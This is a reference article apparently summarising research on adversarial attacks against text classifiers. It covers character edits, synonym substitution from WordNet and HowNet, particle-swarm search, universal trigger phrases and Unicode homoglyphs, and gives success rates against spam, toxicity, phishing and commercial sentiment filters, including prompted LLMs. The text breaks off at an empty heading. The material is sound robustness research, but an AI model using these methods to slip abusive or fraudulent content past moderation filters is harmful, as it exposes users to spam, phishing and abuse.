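# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers by character edits, lexical knowledge bases, swarm search and trigger phrases

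## What counts as an attack on a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed set. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social media platforms use them to find hate speech and rumours. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes how people who want to spread abusive content can alter their posts so that a filter labels them acceptable. An adversarial attack is a deliberate alteration that makes the classifier give a text the wrong label without changing what the right label is.

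Researchers first described the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and work on text followed from about 2017. The example throughout is a short film review, "the film is a quiet delight", whose true label is "positive".

### From words to label probabilities

A neural network works on numbers, so the classifier first splits the text into tokens, the units that the model reads. Depending on the model, a token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The example sentence has 6 tokens in a word-based model and 27 in a character-based one, counting spaces.

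Next, in a step called word embedding, the model looks up each token in a dictionary that holds one list of numbers (a vector) per token. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) explain in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that word-based models often keep one extra entry, "unknown", for everything outside the dictionary. If somebody types "delihgt", the most telling word in the review becomes "unknown", whose vector may have nothing in common with that of "delight". Models that work with pieces of words instead split the misspelling into several familiar fragments, which also changes the numbers.

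The network then combines the vectors into one score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With scores s₁ to s_K for K labels, the probability of label k is exp(s_k) divided by the sum of exp(s₁) through exp(s_K). If the example gets a score of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is "positive". To change the output to "negative", an attacker has to bring the probability of "positive" below 0.5.

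### Why text does not allow tiny changes

An image is a grid of brightness values, and an attacker can add a small amount to each of them. The altered image is usually written x′ = x + Δx, where x is the original image and the size of Δx must stay below a limit ε. If ε is small enough, the two images look the same to a person. Gao and colleagues list three common ways to measure the size of Δx: the largest change to any single value, the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the number of values changed.

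None of this carries over directly to text, because there is no word a thousandth of the way from "quiet" to "loud". An attacker can shift a word's vector slightly, but the new vector normally won't match any word, so the attacker has to round it to the nearest one in the dictionary. That word may be unrelated to the original, because words with similar vectors don't always have similar meanings. Attacks on text therefore measure change in other ways, such as edit distance (the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another).

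A reader can in principle see nearly every change to a text; the main exception is invisible characters. A very small change can also alter the correct answer. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a model that identifies a person's gender. Replacing "she" with "he" changes the output, but the new output is correct, so the attack is invalid. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still distinguishes attacks on text from attacks on images by the discreteness of language and its sensitivity to tokenization.

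### The definition of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it even though its true label has not changed. The classifier under attack is called the victim model. Since no program can verify a true label directly, researchers replace that condition with rules they can check. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines an attack as successful if the altered text achieves the attacker's goal against the model and satisfies every constraint C₁ to C_n that the attacker has set on the pair of original and altered text.

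They sort the constraints into four groups and illustrate them with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- Semantics: the meaning must stay the same. "A winter's day" breaks this rule.
- Grammaticality: the change must not introduce errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- Overlap: the two texts must stay close in their characters. Writing "5umm3r's" and garbling "compare" in the same line goes too far.
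- Non-suspicion: the text must look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but a reader who knows the period will notice.

The constraints that apply depend on the situation. An attacker who relies on misspellings gives up grammaticality. Non-suspicion is irrelevant when people download an illegal copy of a document, because they know that somebody has tampered with it and do not mind. Preserving the meaning also does not always preserve the label. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Studies with human readers describe the goals of these constraints as validity and naturalness. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines a text as valid if people still give it its original label, and as natural if it raises no suspicion of tampering.

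### Targets and access

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, so F(x′) ≠ y, where F is the model, x′ the altered text and y the true label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong label t, so F(x′) = t. With a news classifier that has four topics, getting a sports story labelled as business is harder than getting it labelled as anything but sports. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) notes that the two kinds of attack are the same when there are only two labels.

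Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's parameters and its gradients, which show how much the error would change if a token's vector moved slightly in a given direction. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit texts and see the outputs, and each submission is called a query. In either case, the attacker doesn't change the model or its training data. Gao and colleagues consider the black-box setting more realistic because companies run their classifiers on their own servers. They cite Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, as an example.

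Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, divide black-box attacks into soft-label attacks, where the model returns its probabilities, and hard-label attacks, where it returns only the winning label. If a change to the example sentence lowers "positive" from 0.88 to 0.60, a soft-label attacker knows that the change helped, while a hard-label attacker still sees "positive" and learns very little. According to Guo and colleagues, most commercial services do not return probabilities.

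Queries also cost money, and a long series of nearly identical texts may expose the sender. In the same paper, TextFooler, a well-known soft-label attack, needed an average of 110 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 733 for reviews of about 215 words. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023) also mentions intermediate cases, in which attackers know a model's architecture but not its parameters, or have the parameters from before its final training. An attacker without any inside access can build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, meaning it also works on the real one.

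### The four parts of an attack

In 2020 a group at the University of Virginia released a software library that assembles attacks from interchangeable parts. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe four of them, and most later work has kept the division:

1. The goal, which determines whether an altered text counts as a success.
2. The perturbation, or kind of change, which generates the possible alterations. (The library's own term is "transformation".)
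3. The constraints, which throw out the alterations that break a rule.
4. The search method, which picks the alterations to try and their order.

In one possible attack on the example sentence, the goal is any label other than "positive". The perturbation replaces a word with a synonym, and the constraints allow at most two replacements, each with the same part of speech as the original. For the search, the attacker first deletes each of the six words in turn and records how far the probability of "positive" falls, which takes six queries. Starting with the word whose deletion lowered the probability most, the attacker then tries all its synonyms, keeps the one that lowers the probability furthest, and moves on to the next word until the label changes or the constraints forbid further changes. A large share of published attacks use this procedure, which is called greedy search with word importance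 ranking.

An attack needs a search method because the number of possible altered versions grows exponentially with the length of the text. A text of W words with T substitutes for each has (T + 1)ᵂ − 1 altered versions (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020, *Searching for a Search Method*). With ten substitutes per word, the six-word example has 1,771,560, and a 17-word sentence has more than 10¹⁷.

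The kind of change and the search method are separate choices. Of the 16 attacks that the TextAttack library reproduced in 2020, one combines character edits with the greedy search described above, and another combines the same search with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and their relations. Zang and colleagues provided stronger evidence by varying each choice while holding the other fixed. They attacked a sentiment classifier with two sources of substitute words and several search methods. With WordNet synonyms, replacing greedy search with a particle swarm raised the share of successful attacks from 64.6% to 80.9%. With words from HowNet, a knowledge base that labels word senses with about 2,000 minimal units of meaning, the same replacement raised it from 74.8% to 91.2%. The swarm added about 16 points with either source, and HowNet added about 10 points with either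 search.

Papers often changed the search method and the constraints at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. TextFooler appeared to beat an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm (a search that produces new candidates from the more successful ones). When Morris and colleagues applied identical constraints to the two, the genetic algorithm's search was more successful, and TextFooler's reported lead came from looser rules about which words count as similar. Yoo and colleagues criticized the literature in general for the same problem and ran every search method on the same sets of candidates.

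The division is blurred in some white-box attacks, which use the gradient to propose replacement words, so part of the search happens inside the perturbation. It still remains a good description of most attacks. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds a common structure in many attacks on search engines, reward models and generative models as well as classifiers, and it describes the word-replacement attacks on classifiers as differing in search strategy and constraints.

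### Where the four ideas belong

Surveys usually sort attacks by whether they change characters, words or sentences. Roth and colleagues object that many algorithms differ in a single component, and that a trivial modification can move an algorithm from one category to another. Sorting by the components of an attack works better for the four ideas in this reference.

Character edits and trigger phrases are ways to change an input. A character edit alters letters inside a word. A trigger phrase is a fixed sequence of tokens that the attacker can add to any input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues needed white-box access to find such phrases in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), but anyone can use a finished phrase without access to the model.

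Attacks that use a lexical knowledge base, such as WordNet or HowNet, differ from other word-replacement attacks in where they get their substitutes. They take them from a resource that people compiled by hand, while others may use a word's neighbours in an embedding space or a language model's predictions.

A particle swarm is a search method that maintains many altered sentences at once and moves each towards the best versions found so far. Another component has to supply the replacement words.

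| Idea | What it contributes | "the film is a quiet delight" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Character edit | Kind of change | the film is a quiet delihgt |
| Trigger phrase | Kind of change | zoning tapping fiennes the film is a quiet delight |
| Knowledge base | Source of candidate words | the film is a quiet pleasure |
| Particle swarm | Search method | the movie is a silent pleasure |

Wallace and colleagues found the trigger in the table, which makes a classifier label positive film reviews as negative. The other alterations are invented and only show the form. The swarm search row has three replacements because swarm search is meant to find combinations, but another search method could have found the same sentence.

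### The usual datasets and victim models

Nearly all the experiments use the same few public datasets. The AG News figures below come from Guo and colleagues, and the rest come from Zang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of single sentences from film reviews | 2 | 17 words |
| IMDB | Sentiment of whole film reviews | 2 | 234 words |
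| AG News | Topic of a news item | 4 | 43 words |
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 3 | 8 words |

An attacker can make changes in many places in a long review, but has only a handful of words to work with in SNLI, where attacks usually alter only the second sentence of each pair.

The victim models fall into three generations. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads the tokens in order and keeps a running summary. The two-directional version, BiLSTM, does this from both ends. BERT, released by Google in 2018, first learns to fill in masked words in large amounts of unlabelled text, then trains on labelled examples of the task. Zang and colleagues measured 83.75% accuracy for their BiLSTM and 90.28% for BERT on unaltered SST-2 sentences.

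The third generation consists of general language models prompted to label a text. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, neither of them trained for the task, and Guo and colleagues attack Llama 2, Vicuna and a small version of GPT-4o. These models are well behind the leading systems of late 2026. A prompted model typically answers with the label in words, which puts the attacker in the hard-label setting.

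## Character edits and how the letters are chosen

Character edits are easy to make, but finding ones that change the classifier's label is hard, because even a short sentence has over a thousand possible misspellings and often only a few of them succeed. The main methods, published between 2017 and 2024, differ mostly in how they choose which letters to change.

### Edit distance and the number of candidates

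The usual measure of how much a character attack changes a text is edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting character-level adversarial attacks*, illustrate it with the word "Hello". "Helo", "Hallo" and "Helloo" are each one edit away, and "Haloo" is two edits away. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in "delihgt", counts as two edits because the definition has no swap operation.

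A program computes the distance by comparing the two texts from the left. If their first characters match, it removes both and adds nothing to the distance. If they differ, it tries three moves (removing the first character of one text, of the other, or of both), finds the distance between the remaining texts after each move, and adds 1 to the smallest. It repeats the same steps on the remaining texts to find their distance.

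The possible edits are easier to count with a blank marker in every gap of the text, including the two ends, so that "Hello" becomes "_H_e_l_l_o_" with 11 positions. Each single-character edit then overwrites one position. Writing a letter over a marker inserts the letter, writing a marker over a letter deletes it, and writing a letter over another letter replaces it. A text of n characters has 2n + 1 positions, and an alphabet of A symbols plus the marker gives A + 1 choices for each, so there are at most (A + 1)(2n + 1) one-edit variants.

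The example sentence "the film is a quiet delight" has 27 characters, which gives 55 positions for an edit. A is also 27, counting the 26 letters and the space, so the limit is 28 × 55 = 1,540 single edits. Some of these edits produce the same text and some leave the sentence unchanged, so there are 1,458 different misspellings. After an insertion, the sentence has 57 positions, which allows up to 1,540 × 1,596, or about 2.5 million, sequences of two edits. The limit for three edits is about 4 billion.

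Checking every possible character edit is feasible for one edit but soon becomes impractical as more are allowed. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) measured how long this takes for character-level classifiers. Checking every one-edit variant took 15.33 seconds per AG News item and nearly 979 seconds per article in a collection of fake news. With two edits, the check ran out of time on both datasets.

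### Why a misspelling changes the label

How much a typo matters depends on the units the model reads. In a word-based model, almost any typo turns a word into "unknown". Gao and colleagues point out that there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a model's dictionary often has no more than 50,000 entries, so a random typo almost never produces another word in the dictionary. It hardly matters which letter the attacker changes, because "delihgt", "delght" and "delixht" all get the same "unknown" vector. In their tests on a word-based model, the kind of typo made little difference, and neither did enlarging the dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words.

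A model that reads pieces of words might split "delihgt" into "del", "ih" and "gt", which have little connection to pleasure. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) supports this explanation with results from a recent fine-tuned model. The model's accuracy fell only slightly when character changes left the token sequence mostly intact, and it fell further the more the changes disrupted the tokens.

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) found that a character-based model did not cope better, even though it can read "delihgt" as seven letters of which five are in place. Their victim model first combines the characters of each word into a word vector. They altered single characters and looked up which known words had vectors most similar to that of the altered word.

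| Original | After one edit | Nearest known words |
|---|---|---|
| local | loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| talk | taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| ships | hips | dips, hops, lips, hits |
| past | pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
| lowered | owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |

A human reader would guess "local" from "loral" in most sentences, but the model places "loral" near "moral". Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a character-based model is more vulnerable to small changes because it produces a separate vector for every possible string, which packs the vectors closely together. The table illustrates such errors but doesn't measure how often they occur, since they picked words whose original was missing from the altered word's five nearest neighbours.

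### Reading the best letter off the gradient

HotFlip is a white-box method that relies on the model representing each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every symbol in the alphabet. The entry for the current character is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing character a with character b, which Ebrahimi and colleagues call a flip, therefore changes the entry for a from 1 to 0 and the entry for b from 0 to 1.

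Let J be the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. For a classifier, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability of the true label. The gradient gives the rate at which J changes with each entry of each one-hot vector. For character j of word i, the estimated effect of a flip from a to b is

∂J/∂x_ij^(b) − ∂J/∂x_ij^(a)

where x_ij^(b) is the entry for b. The attacker picks the position and the letter for which this difference is largest. The calculation takes one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. After that, every possible flip in the text has an estimate. An attacker who wanted the exact loss for each flip would have to run the model 702 times on the 27-character example.

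Suppose the model gives "the film is a quiet delight" a probability of 0.88 for "positive", so J is 0.13. The gradient values below are invented.

| Flip | Gradient for new letter | Gradient for old letter | Estimated rise in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delight" to "dekight" | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1.3 |
| "delight" to "delipht" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| "quiet" to "duiet" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The attacker chooses "dekight". If the estimate were exact, J would rise to 1.43 and the probability of "positive" would drop to 0.24. But the gradient only describes the slope at the starting point, and a flip is a large step. The true loss might be 0.60, giving a probability of 0.55, so the label would still be "positive" and the attacker would need another flip.

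Insertions and deletions can also be treated as flips. Inserting a letter shifts all later letters of the word one place to the right, and deleting one shifts them to the left, so each edit amounts to a series of flips. The attacker adds up the estimates for these flips and divides the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of flips. Without this division, longer series would look more effective merely because they contain more changes.

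HotFlip uses beam search to choose a sequence of edits. After each edit, it keeps the best b texts and extends each by one more edit, whereas greedy search keeps only the best text. Beam search can therefore keep an edit that scores lower at first but works well with a later one. The score of a sequence is the sum of the estimates for its edits, with the gradient recomputed after each edit. For r edits, the search needs on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Computing exact losses would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

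Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on AG News with a model that combines a character-reading convolutional network (CNN, a network that slides small filters along its input) with an LSTM. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters, kept 10 texts in the beam, and could only produce words missing from the vocabulary, so that a typo could not turn one real word into another. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the wrong label with at least a set probability. At a threshold of 0.5, successful attacks changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Even at a threshold of 0.9, the attack worked on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, especially at high thresholds, and a black-box attacker who tried random characters did worse still. About 80% of the chosen edits were flips, and deletions were twice as common as insertions.

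Changing a single character was sometimes enough to change the classification. The model classified an item about Soweto's centenary, which ended with "a mood of optimism", as world news with a probability of 57%. When "mood" was changed to "mooP", the model classified the item as science and technology with a probability of 95%. The capital letter is easy to notice, though, and nothing in the method discourages such edits.

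They also tested whether readers still understood the altered texts. At least three crowd workers labelled each of 600 news items by topic, and half of the items had been altered. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the original items and 85.71% on the altered ones, a drop of 1.78 percentage points, which suggests that the edits rarely hid the topic. The workers were not asked whether the texts looked altered, so the result is evidence about validity, not naturalness.

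Because HotFlip is fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also generate adversarial examples during training and add them to the training data. They then attacked the newly trained models with flips.

| Training | Errors on unaltered texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
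| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip examples helped most and even reduced errors on ordinary news items. Training on random typos gave almost no protection against typos chosen by an attacker. Even after HotFlip training, the attack still succeeded on 69% of texts. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the attacks used in training and testing. To save time in training, they computed a single gradient and flipped 20% of the characters at once, while the test attack used beam search.

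The same formula works for whole words if the one-hot vector has an entry for each word in the vocabulary, but it produced far fewer successful attacks than it did with characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the new word to have a similar vector and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". With one or two replacements, they fooled a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, or 2% of the SST-2 test sentences that it had classified correctly. Word attacks need stricter rules, which exclude most candidates, because readers can't recover the original word from its replacement as they can from a misspelling, so the new word must preserve the meaning.

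### Ranking the words without a gradient

DeepWordBug, the black-box attack by Gao and colleagues, first looks for the words that most affect the model's output, then misspells them with little regard for which letters it changes. For a model that takes single characters as input, the same procedure ranks characters instead of words.

Gao and colleagues tried four scoring functions for finding the important tokens. F is the model's score for its original prediction, and x₁ to x_n are the tokens.

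1. Replace-1 compares the full text with a version in which token x_i is "unknown". The score is the difference in F.
2. The temporal head score is F(x₁ … x_i) − F(x₁ … x_(i−1)). For "quiet" in the example, it compares "the film is a quiet" with "the film is a".
3. The temporal tail score is F(x_i … x_n) − F(x_(i+1) … x_n). For the same word, it compares "quiet delight" with "delight".
4. The combined score is the head score plus the tail score multiplied by a constant λ.

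The attacker sorts the tokens by score and edits them in order, starting with the highest, using one of four operations on each. "Team" becomes "Taem" by a swap, "Texm" by a substitution, "Tem" by a deletion or "Tezam" by an insertion. The letters are chosen at random. The attacker stops when the edits reach a fixed limit on edit distance, without checking the label along the way. This keeps the number of queries low, since it grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but some edits may be unnecessary.

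Gao and colleagues ran the attack on eight datasets with a limit of 30 edits. They targeted a word-based bidirectional LSTM and a character-based CNN. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each model lost on average.

| Choice of tokens | Word-LSTM | Char-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.82% | 10.97% |
| Size of the gradient (white-box) | 16.46% | 22.06% |
| Replace-1 | 63.02% | 48.58% |
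| Temporal head | 44.40% | 11.05% |
| Temporal tail | 68.05% | 31.79% |
| Combined | 64.38% | 30.35% |

The accuracy losses usually quoted for DeepWordBug, 68% for the Word-LSTM and 48% for the Char-CNN, are the largest for each model and come from different scoring functions. They are percentages of the original accuracy. On AG News, for instance, the temporal tail score cut the Word-LSTM's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, a relative loss of 76%. The temporal scores did much worse on the CNN, probably because they suit a model that reads tokens in order.

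A budget of 30 edits is generous for short texts. In the word-based model, each substitution changes a different word, and AG News items average about 41 words, so the attacker could misspell nearly three quarters of a typical item. The spam result is more convincing. Enron emails average 190 words, so 30 edits affect about 16% of a typical email, but the model's accuracy still fell from 96.4% to 25.8%. On AG News, choosing words at random left accuracy at 89.3%, a surprisingly small loss if most of the words really became "unknown".

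Black-box scores beat the gradient here, although HotFlip did well with it. HotFlip uses the gradient to estimate the effect of a particular letter at a particular place, while the baseline in DeepWordBug uses only its size to decide which token to edit, then makes a random edit. Gao and colleagues conclude that the size of the gradient is a poor guide to a token's importance. A further reason may be that the vector for "unknown" is too far from most words' vectors for the gradient at the original word to predict the effect of the replacement well.

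The edited texts also fooled models other than the one under attack. When Gao and colleagues tested them on LSTMs with a different architecture or different word vectors, accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. All of these models handle an "unknown" token in much the same way, and they probably rely on some of the same words to classify a topic or sentiment.

### Choosing among five changes

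Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, kept the idea of ranking words and took more care over the change itself. For each important word, they prepared five alternatives, which they called bugs:

- Insert: put a space into the word, as in "f oolish". They meant this for words of fewer than six letters, because a longer one might break into two real words.
- Delete: remove a letter other than the first or last ("folish").
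- Swap: exchange two neighbouring letters, again leaving the first and last in place ("fooilsh").
- Sub-C: replace a character with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard ("fo0lish", with a zero).
- Sub-W: replace the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors ("silly").

With white-box access, the attacker ranks the words by the gradient of the true label's probability. With black-box access, the attacker first submits each sentence by itself, discards those that the model labels differently from the full text, and sorts the rest by the model's confidence. The attacker then ranks the words within each sentence by deleting them one at a time. Ranking sentences first saves time because a long review often contains only a few sentences of opinion.

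Both versions then follow the greedy search described earlier, using the five bugs instead of synonyms. After each change, the Universal Sentence Encoder converts the original and altered texts into vectors, and the attack ends in failure if their similarity is 0.8 or below.

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger's black-box attack on commercial services in 2018. It succeeded on 100% of IMDB reviews against Amazon's and Microsoft's sentiment services, 97.1% against IBM's and 70.1% against Google's, while changing 1.2% to 8.6% of the words. DeepWordBug succeeded on 34.5% to 68.1% against the same four services, changing 10% of the words. Google's Perspective was more resistant, but TextBugger got 60.1% of toxic comments past it. In one review, inserting a space in "weak" and replacing one character with a look-alike in both "Unfortunately" and "terrible" changed Amazon's verdict from 100% negative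 to 89% positive. Li and colleagues reported the flaws to the companies, which promised to fix them, so these figures are only of historical interest.

Of the five changes, the attack chose inserted spaces most often against Amazon and Microsoft, and Sub-C most often against IBM and in all the tests on toxic comments. It seldom chose Sub-W, perhaps because a replacement close in meaning tends to leave the score unchanged.

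Sub-W, the word-substitution edit, makes TextBugger hard to classify. Surveys generally call TextBugger a character-level attack, yet one of its published examples only replaces a whole word. The boundary is unclear even within Sub-W, since Li and colleagues use it for the changes from "cliches" to "cliche" and "no" to "No", which each alter a single character. Other papers classify attacks differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, list typos among the word-level attacks. *Q-FAKER* (2025) puts TextFooler and PWWS in the character-level group, although both replace whole words with synonyms. Comparing "character-level" success rates from different papers therefore requires checking which edits each attack could make.

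Li and colleagues passed the altered texts through a spelling checker, which reduced the attack's success rate on Perspective from 60.1% to 35.6%. But the checker repaired fewer than 10% of the whole-word replacements, and Li and colleagues note that an attacker could respond by using more of them.

A group of 297 crowd workers labeled 500 original and 500 altered texts. They gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. When asked to mark suspicious words, they found 30.1% of the deliberate changes and 38.0% of the errors that were already there. Inserted spaces were the easiest to spot and whole-word replacements the hardest.

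*ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack, reports worse results for TextBugger. In its tests, TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average and altered 97.67% of the web addresses in a set of Twitter messages. A spam message with a broken link is useless to the spammer, so *ReinforceBug* calls TextBugger's success rate an overestimate. The similarity threshold does not prevent this damage, because one wrong character in an address is unlikely to change a sentence encoder's output much.

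Adversarial training looks far more effective in Li and colleagues' paper than in HotFlip. After they added 2,000 altered reviews to the training data, the attack's success rate against an LSTM on IMDB fell from 86.7% to 11.6%. But they describe the second figure as the share of adversarial texts that the retrained model still misclassified, which suggests that they reused existing texts instead of running the attack again. In HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues let the attacker search again on the retrained model, which is a harder test.

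### Testing every position with a space

TextBugger and DeepWordBug choose a word first and then a change inside it. Charmer, the attack by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, ranks individual positions, including the gaps between characters, and then tries the whole alphabet at the best ones. It needs only the model's scores. One round works as follows:

1. Put a marker into every gap, as in the count above. The example sentence then has 55 positions.
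2. Write a space into each position in turn and record the loss. This produces texts such as "del ight" and "deli ht". Where the text already has a space, remove it instead, which gives "quietdelight".
3. Keep the n positions with the highest loss. The standard setting is n = 20.
4. At each of these positions, try every character of the alphabet and also a deletion.
5. Keep the single variant with the highest loss. If the model now gives a wrong label, stop. Otherwise start again from this variant.

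The loss is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one. If the right label has a probability of 0.88 and the wrong one 0.12, the loss is −0.76. The attack succeeds when the loss reaches zero. The standard limit is 10 rounds, or 20 for the longer AG News items. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use all the characters that occur in the dataset as the alphabet, so that the attack does not introduce symbols new to the model.

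For the running example with its 27 symbols, a round takes 55 queries to rank the positions and 20 × 28 = 560 to try the characters, 615 in all. Two rounds take about 1,230 queries, compared with about 2.5 million for all sequences of two edits. Ranking the positions again in every round matters because the first edit may change which parts of the text most affect the model's output. If the model no longer recognizes "delight", the next most useful position may be in "quiet".

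The space tests how sensitive a position is, on the assumption that where a space does damage, other characters will too. To check this, Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked BERT with single edits to SST-2 sentences, which had 214 positions on average, and varied n from 1 to 70. The success rate rose with n, but only slightly beyond 20, and for every n it was well above the rate for randomly chosen positions. The ranking added about a quarter of a second per sentence. A faster version keeps only one position. For Llama 2, where each query takes a lot of computation, they first mask the tokens one at a time and then rank positions only within the most important tokens.

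Charmer is greedy, so it can miss two edits that work only together. For single edits, its results can be checked against an exhaustive search. The character-based AG News classifier in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* was correct on 69.63% of unaltered items. With one edit per item, Charmer reduced this to 54.47%, only 0.04 percentage points above the 54.43% reached by trying every possible edit. With two edits, Charmer reduced accuracy to 37.77%, but there is no exhaustive result to compare it with.

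Charmer does not protect a word's first and last letters as TextBugger does, and it may edit the same word several times. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that a word may become unreadable as long as the sentence keeps its overall meaning. Charmer usually needs few edits (1.47 on average for BERT on SST-2), which limits the damage, but in a short sentence an unreadable word can be the one that decides the label.

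### Character edits on current classifiers

These methods still work on recent systems. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested eight text-editing attacks against current decision models on tasks including film-review sentiment, multiple-choice questions and SMS spam. Charmer had the highest success rate in all four groups of data on which the eight attacks could be compared. It also used the most queries on average, and the attacks did not have equal query budgets, so part of its lead may come from the longer search.

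Older attacks remain effective against smaller classifiers, which many organizations still use. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), TextBugger reduced the accuracy of five phishing detectors from 47–91% to 5–24%.

For some models, the attacker does not have to search. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) attacked five BERT-type sentiment classifiers without ranking the characters. One attack inserted diacritics, the small marks that indicate vowels in Arabic, which everyday writing mostly omits.

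| Model | Accuracy before | With inserted diacritics | With dialect spellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% | 91% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 15% | 64% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% | 65% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% | 80% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% | 97% |

The models differ widely on the same task. They were fine-tuned on tweets without diacritics, so they did not learn to handle the marks at that stage. Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT resisted a related attack, which used similar-looking letters, because it had earlier been trained on a large collection of irregular tweets in many dialects. The same explanation may apply here. Adversarial training raised AraBERT's accuracy on texts with diacritics from 2% to about 23%, which is still worse than guessing between two labels.

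A different diacritic can turn an Arabic word into another word, so some of the altered tweets may have changed meaning. Comparing the texts with sentence encoders can't show whether a reader would still give the original label.

Large language models seem to handle ordinary typos much better. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews earlier tests of misspelled input, in which GPT-4 was the most robust model and came close to human readers. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) severely disrupted tokenization, for example by inserting invisible characters between the visible ones, and current models still tolerated a surprising amount of this noise.

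Such tolerance does not carry over directly to an attack, because an attacker chooses the edits that do the most harm. Even the much weaker models of 2018 handled random changes well. When Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words in IMDB reviews, they fooled their three white-box target models on fewer than 3% of the texts. TextBugger fooled the same models on 87% to 95% while changing fewer words. A low error rate on ordinary typos helps honest users who type badly, but a classifier that has to withstand deliberate evasion needs a separate test with edits chosen to fool it.

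## Look-alike and invisible characters

Some character edits are much harder for a reader to spot than a misspelling such as "delihgt", because they change the codes a computer uses to store the text but leave it looking the same, or nearly the same, on the screen.

Most software stores text in Unicode, a standard that gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter "e" is U+0065, and the look-alike Cyrillic letter is U+0435. A font supplies the drawn shape, or glyph, and most fonts draw these two letters identically. Different characters with the same or very similar glyphs are called homoglyphs. Other code points have no glyph, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), which marks where a line may break.

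| Version of "delight" | On the screen | Characters | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spelling | delight | 7 | 7 |
| Two letters swapped | delihgt | 7 | 7 |
| Cyrillic letter for "e" | delight | 7 | 8 |
| Zero-width space after "de" | delight | 8 | 10 |

The Cyrillic letter and the zero-width space each have an edit distance of one and the swap has an edit distance of two, yet only the swap is visible. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) call a change to the encoding imperceptible if the text looks exactly the same when displayed according to the standard, or if an average reader would not notice the difference in common fonts.

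Fraudsters used such tricks long before researchers tried them on neural networks. In July 2000, a site at "paypaI.com", with a capital "I" in place of the final "l", collected passwords from PayPal customers. *Stumbling Blocks* (2024) traces the idea of homoglyph attacks in computer security to a 2002 paper. According to *Fall of Giants* (2021), in late 2018 a security team found phishing emails that used zero-width characters inside links to get past Microsoft's filters.

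### How the tokenizer breaks up the word

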